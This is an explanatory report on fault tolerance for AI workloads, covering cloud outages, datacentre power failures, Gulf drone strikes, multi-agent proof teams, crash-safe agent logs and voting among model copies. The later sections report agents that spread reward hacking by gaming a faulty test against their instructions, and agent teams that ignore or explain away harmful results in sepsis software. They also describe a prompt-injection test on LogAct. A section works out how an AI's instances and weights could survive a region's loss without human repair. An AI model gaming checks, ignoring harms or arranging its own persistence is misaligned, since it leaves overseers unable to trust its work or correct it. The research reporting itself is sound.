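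A second backlog then formed in the system that sends network settings to new servers. Some servers entered service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks. The checks alternated between failure and success, and automatic software removed working machines from service. At 9:36 am, engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the working machines back.

AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate users. It was built to cope if the system holding account information failed to respond, but that system sent invalid responses instead. Faulty processors can do similar harm when they return wrong results rather than failing outright.

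### AI services that failed

The companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity reported disruptions, according to Michigan Public. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wrote that "the root cause is an AWS issue", NDTV reported.

The evidence about ChatGPT is less direct. IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI notice that reports about two hours of login problems and recovery at 9:43 am, but doesn't name a cause. If that time is Universal Time, recovery came at 2:43 am Pacific time, three minutes after DynamoDB's customers had reconnected, so AWS was probably responsible. OpenAI's models may have been running normally while some users couldn't log in.

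Anthropic's claude.ai also failed for a few minutes that day, but IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) records a faulty software release as the cause.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose two sites hold copies of the same data and are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that 0.1% of the time a shared cause stops both. Each site is still down 1% of the time in total, so its own separate faults account for about 0.9%. Both sites are then down

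0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108% of the time

which is about 11 times as often. A third copy barely improves on this:

| Sites with a copy | All down, independent failures | All down, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |
| 2 | 53 minutes a year | 9.5 hours a year |
| 3 | 32 seconds a year | 8.8 hours a year |

The shared cause alone accounts for 8.8 hours a year, and extra copies cannot reduce that. An outage of 14 and a half hours is 0.17% of a year. An hours-long failure in the same region four years earlier also began with DNS errors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Even one outage of 14 and a half hours every four years would average 0.04%, four times the figure for two independent sites.

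In Northern Virginia, the shared cause was the software that coordinated the zones. Copies in other regions gave better protection. Customers whose DynamoDB tables had replicas elsewhere could still use those, although changes took much longer to copy between them and Virginia. But for about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one common type of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because it looked up their permissions in Virginia.

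AWS afterwards turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, presumably because other regions ran the same code. The flaw caused an outage in only one region because triggering it required an unlucky sequence of delays, which occurred only there. Google's outage of June 2025 spread further because Spanner had copied the faulty data worldwide.

### One power line for a whole building

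Physical faults can also stop many machines at once. In 2025, Meta had to switch off one of its datacentres after an excavator damaged a power pole, according to Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025). Meta has also begun to put servers in large tents to add capacity quickly. Each tent draws power from one set of high-capacity switches, instead of the two sets used in its older buildings.

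Meta had two serious power failures at older sites. In March 2022, an explosion and fire at a substation cut off one supply for two days. In September 2023, both of a site's supplies failed when two transformers overheated, and repairs took three months. Other supplies took over in both cases, so no servers lost power, but Meta says failures this severe would be catastrophic for a tent.

The failure of a tent could affect many more machines than the tent contains. Meta divides each tent into ten failure domains and keeps enough spare capacity in a region to replace one domain. Losing two at once would probably bring down the region's services, and losing a tent would remove all ten. If the tent held essential control software, the region's failure could also make storage unavailable to neighbouring regions and stop their training jobs.

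Meta limits this risk by placing replicas carefully. One of its basic coordination services needs at least three of its five replicas running. In a region with four buildings, two replicas must share a building. If that building fails, the remaining three are just enough, but Meta can't take any of them down for an update until it has replaced the two it lost. Meta also switches off parts of its own infrastructure in planned exercises to test such arrangements.

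Synchronous training can damage power equipment because all the GPUs' demand for power rises and falls together. In *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said the physical stress was evident. Some operators have had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. One person said that gas turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Another, who works in datacentre finance, said that some facilities are running only about 80% of the time. That would mean 73 days of downtime a year, but it is one anonymous estimate and may describe only a few troubled sites.

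Operators can smooth out power demand with batteries or by running meaningless calculations on idle GPUs, which wastes electricity. A synchronous job spread over several sites would make demand at all of them rise and fall together, so their equipment might wear out at similar times.

Heat can affect an even wider area. In May 2026, the US Energy Department authorised the grid operator that serves northern Virginia to cut power to datacentres because of unusually hot weather, as Bove (2026) reports in *This summer’s heat is a live stress test for data centers*. Many companies have datacentres there, so moving work to another company's site nearby might not avoid a cut.

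### Drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS datacentres in the Gulf. AWS confirmed that two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to Chan of the Associated Press. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to put out fires did further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises datacentres on reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

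The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. As TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out, this defeated standard recovery plans that relied on copies in several zones. A database with one replica in each zone would have had only one of its three replicas left, too few for a majority.

AWS's expectations for recovery worsened over the following months. On 2 March, Reuters (2026) reported that recovery might take at least a day. By the end of April, AWS expected it to take several months, according to *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (Arab News, 2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain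 had spread to several zones, which was more than AWS had designed its copies to survive.

On 2 March, a status update reproduced by IsDown (2026) suggested that customers in Bahrain restart either in another zone there or in another region. In April, a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline, so anyone who had chosen another local zone would have had to move again.

Most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Chan observed in the first days that the attacks had caused only local disruption, unlike earlier AWS software failures with worldwide effects. The software fault in Virginia affected services around the world for less than a day, while the damage in the Gulf affected fewer people but permanently destroyed data.

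### What an AI would lose with a region

Suppose an AI has instances in several regions and one region fails. Its losses would depend on the cause:

| | October 2025 fault | A tent loses power | Gulf attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances already running there | Mostly continue, though users may be unable to reach them | Stop | Stop |
| Work held only in the chips' memory | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Weights or notes stored only there | Kept, but perhaps out of reach for hours | Kept on drives | Lost in the worst-hit zones |
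| Starting new instances there | Unreliable for nearly 11 hours | Impossible until power returns | Impossible for months |

A long training job could have stopped during the October outage even if all its servers were working when the fault began. On 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 18 minutes, it would have had 36 failures in those 11 hours. Any failure that required a new server would have stopped the job unless it had standby machines.

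The cheapest precaution is to keep a copy of the weights in another region. Beam's terabyte of weights would take 27 minutes to send over a link of 5 gigabits a second. Sending its 6 terabytes of training state to another region every hour would take 13 gigabits a second. If the job's region disappeared, it would then lose between one and two hours of work, because each copy is already an hour old when it finishes arriving. An AI that shared a memory between instances would also need replicas of that memory in at least three regions, so that if one failed, the other two could still form a majority.

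A saved copy is useful only if there are accelerators to run it. If the work is spread evenly over *k* regions, surviving the loss of one without slowing down takes spare capacity equal to 1/(*k* − 1) of the normal load, which is 50% for three regions and 10% for 11. Meta says that large reserves of this kind may be too expensive for GPUs. Renting replacements after a disaster could also be difficult, because the lost region's other customers would be looking for them too. In an interview for *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, stressed how scarce capacity for running AI models already is.

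Separate instances with the same aims could continue with fewer copies. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo could also continue without the learners in the lost region, if its synchroniser was somewhere else. A single synchronous job across all the regions would stop until its software removed the missing machines.

### How long a cluster lasts without repairs

People made the repairs in all these cases. The October fault was in software, so a capable AI with the right permissions might have fixed it. But some of AWS's repair tools relied on DynamoDB and didn't work until 1:15 am. An AI would have needed instances outside the region, and tools and logins that didn't depend on the failed services. Replacing a transformer or rebuilding a datacentre also takes spare parts and people or machines on site.

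The failure rates that Quirk and colleagues assume for Meta's trays and racks give a rough idea of how soon a cluster would need such help. Without repairs, the share of GPUs still usable after *t* hours would be

exp(−*t*/20,000 − *t*/10,000) = exp(−*t*/6,667)

Half the cluster would be gone after about six months and 73% after a year. A job that kept 12% of the cluster's GPUs in reserve would run out of spares in about five weeks, even if it could use every one of them. The decline might be slower, since software can clear some faults by restarting a machine. It could also be much faster, because the formula leaves out the building's power and cooling, where a single failure can stop every rack at once.

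## Teams of AI agents: shared work, lost workers and shared errors

Separate instances with the same aims would best withstand the loss of a region, and companies already run small versions of this arrangement, with dozens or hundreds of copies of one model working on a single task. Each copy runs as an agent, which means software repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, carries out that action and adds the result to the conversation.

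### How dozens of agents wrote one proof

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

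Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once they had Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared graph of everything left to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, calls each unit of work a card. The process was roughly as follows:

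1. An agent posts a statement on a card. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, any agent can split it into smaller ones on cards of their own.
2. Other agents usually check that a new statement is true before anyone tries to prove it.
3. An agent looks up which cards are ready, picks one and writes a proof, which may assume the statements on the cards directly below.
4. The platform compiles the proof, and marks the card as proved once every card below it is proved too.

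No agent has to keep the whole proof in its working memory. If an agent stops, the team loses only the work it hadn't posted.

Checking one card at a time can miss faults in the whole project. If the proof of statement A assumed B and the proof of B assumed A, each file would compile although neither statement had been proved. After the last card closed, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. It also ran nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's core checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a short, bogus proof of the same theorem appear as checked. A separately written checker will catch such a bug unless its programmers made the same mistake.

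### A team of a thousand

In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction, as Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a shared collection, where a grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

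The team generated a third as much text as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it had a head start: a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

Anthropic had first put the agents on one shared machine. With about 100 agents, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. A single failure on the shared machine could affect every agent, so Anthropic gave each one its own virtual machine.

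By a rough calculation, such a team running on 1,000 servers would have about eight hardware failures in 28.7 hours, based on the average rate of 6.5 per 1,000 node-days in Meta's research clusters. Each failure would stop a synchronous training job but would remove only 0.1% of the team. In practice, several virtual machines often share one server, so agents would disappear in groups. Losing the lead agent could do more harm, because it gives the helpers their work. A replacement could take over only if the lead had written down its plan.

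### What survives when an agent's machine dies

Any replica can run the same weights, so the only things unique to an agent's machine are the conversation, some files and any running program. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that saves the conversation and every action in a log on other machines. A 30-second programming task produced a log of only 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the agent's standard instructions. The log includes the model's replies because a second copy of the model could answer the same text differently, through random sampling or rounding. A replacement agent reads the old replies and continues from there.

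A training job can return to a checkpoint because the checkpoint contains everything that matters. But returning an agent to an earlier point in its conversation doesn't undo what it has done outside the conversation, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's data.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for 400. It sends the payment, but its machine fails before it records the payment. The replacement agent finds an unpaid invoice and pays again, so the supplier receives 800. If the agent instead recorded the payment before sending it, a failure between the two steps would leave the invoice marked as paid, and the supplier would receive nothing.

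The remedy is to log the intention first, then act, then log the result. The agent writes "pay 400 for invoice 731, reference P-17" and sends the payment with that reference. After a crash, its replacement compares the log with the bank's records:

| When the machine failed | In the log | At the bank | What the replacement does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before logging the intention | Nothing | No payment | Starts the task afresh |
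| After logging, before paying | Intention | No payment | Pays, using reference P-17 |
| After paying, before logging the result | Intention | Payment P-17 | Logs the result and doesn't pay again |
| After logging the result | Intention and result | Payment P-17 | Moves on to the next task |

A crash just before the payment and a crash just after it leave identical logs, so the replacement has to check with the bank whether the payment went through. If the bank offers no way to look up a payment, the replacement can't find out and should ask a person. Balakrishnan and colleagues want each action to happen at most once, so their system never simply repeats an unfinished action.

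The old machine may be slow or disconnected rather than failed, so two instances could act at once. In LogAct, each new instance adds a log entry naming itself as in charge, and the other parts of the system ignore any actions the old one proposes after that. A payment already on its way to the bank can't be recalled this way, so the safest arrangement is for the bank to treat two requests with the same reference as one.

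Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on an agent that was computing checksums for 2,000 folders. They stopped it after 1,184 because it was too slow. A second agent read the log, counted the finished folders, found out why the first method was slow and completed the other 816 in 0.36 seconds, after about half a minute of preparation. The result is encouraging, but computing a checksum twice does no harm, so the test didn't involve the risk in the payment example. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean recovery, because it depends on the model's judgement.

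Distance would add little delay to this kind of log. The second agent's model took 5 to 9 seconds to decide on each step. A step adds about five entries, so even if each entry took the 72 milliseconds that F1 needed to write across the United States, logging would add less than 0.4 seconds per step.

### Voting among copies of one model

Asking several agents the same question and accepting the majority's answer may protect against errors that a log can't correct, such as wrong answers from an agent that keeps running. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

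Copies of one model learned the same things from the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they share a blind spot, they all give the same wrong answer, and voting doesn't correct it. The table includes a middle case, in which a shared blind spot makes every agent wrong on 5% of questions and separate errors account for the rest of each agent's 10% error rate.

| Agents voting | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
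|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

In the middle case, adding voters never brings the error rate below 5%. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. When three independent agents all agree, they are wrong about once in 700 times, but with the shared blind spot they are wrong about once in 17.

The procedures that tolerate Byzantine faults have the same weakness, since they need more than two-thirds of the participants to be correct. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that no one can reasonably assume a limit on how many agents will misbehave, and that running enough copies would cost too much.

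LogAct instead lets different kinds of checker vote on each intention before the agent acts. In one test, the data an agent read contained planted instructions to do something harmful. Without protection, 48.2% of these attacks succeeded against an older model. A set of fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, but blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only 49.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 81.4%. Adding a second copy of the same model, which could overrule the rules after reading the log, raised task completion to 78.4% without letting more attacks through. The copy helped despite having the same weights, probably because it had different information and a different job. However, the result overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers had a model write them based on the unprotected agent's behaviour in the same test.

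The Fermat timeline also contains examples of copies correcting each other. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent realised it had approved a different false lemma, partly because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had made and corrected the same mistake in its own work. These may have been the same agent or two different ones, and a few examples can't show how often copies share a mistake. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on this mistake, but most tasks have no such checker.

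### Mistakes that agents learn from each other

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up mistakes they would rarely make alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

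When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

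The results depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Many of the other results, including those from the networks, come from a single OpenAI model. With that model, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

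Replacement, the usual remedy for a broken machine, also worked on agents to some extent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. The weights never changed during these experiments, so the habit must have persisted mainly through the conversation.

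Agents in a team may also check less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. Both had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each untreated patient, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

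The teams' software caught far fewer cases with three of the five models. The gap in the share caught was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A gap of 59 points means the teams' software missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

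Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own module, so sometimes no one tested the complete software on patient data. When agents in a team found a harmful result, they were more likely than a lone agent to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to provide a written safety specification and make one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

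These were failures of judgement. The chips worked correctly, so better hardware, spare machines and checksums would have made no difference.

### The same weights but separate memories

Agents that share weights have the same skills and, in similar situations, have similar aims and make similar mistakes. Their aims can still change when the situation does. In both studies, a model that usually behaved well alone could behave much worse in a team, even though its weights were the same.

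Sharing weights also does not let one agent know what another has just done. Three minutes after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent was still working from an earlier reading in which it was open. The agents also repeated a lot of work. According to Claude's own later assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Proving each card separately made some repetition likely, but it also let the agents work in parallel. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a riskier case, in which two agents change shared files based on outdated information and the software cannot detect it.

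The limit on how much a team can share is each agent's working memory, not the network. The thousand agents generated about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or 19,000 a second. At four bytes per token, that is under 80 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. But an agent that could hold a million tokens in its working memory would fill it with less than a minute of the team's output. Each agent therefore has to work from a small selection of what the others have written, wherever their machines are.
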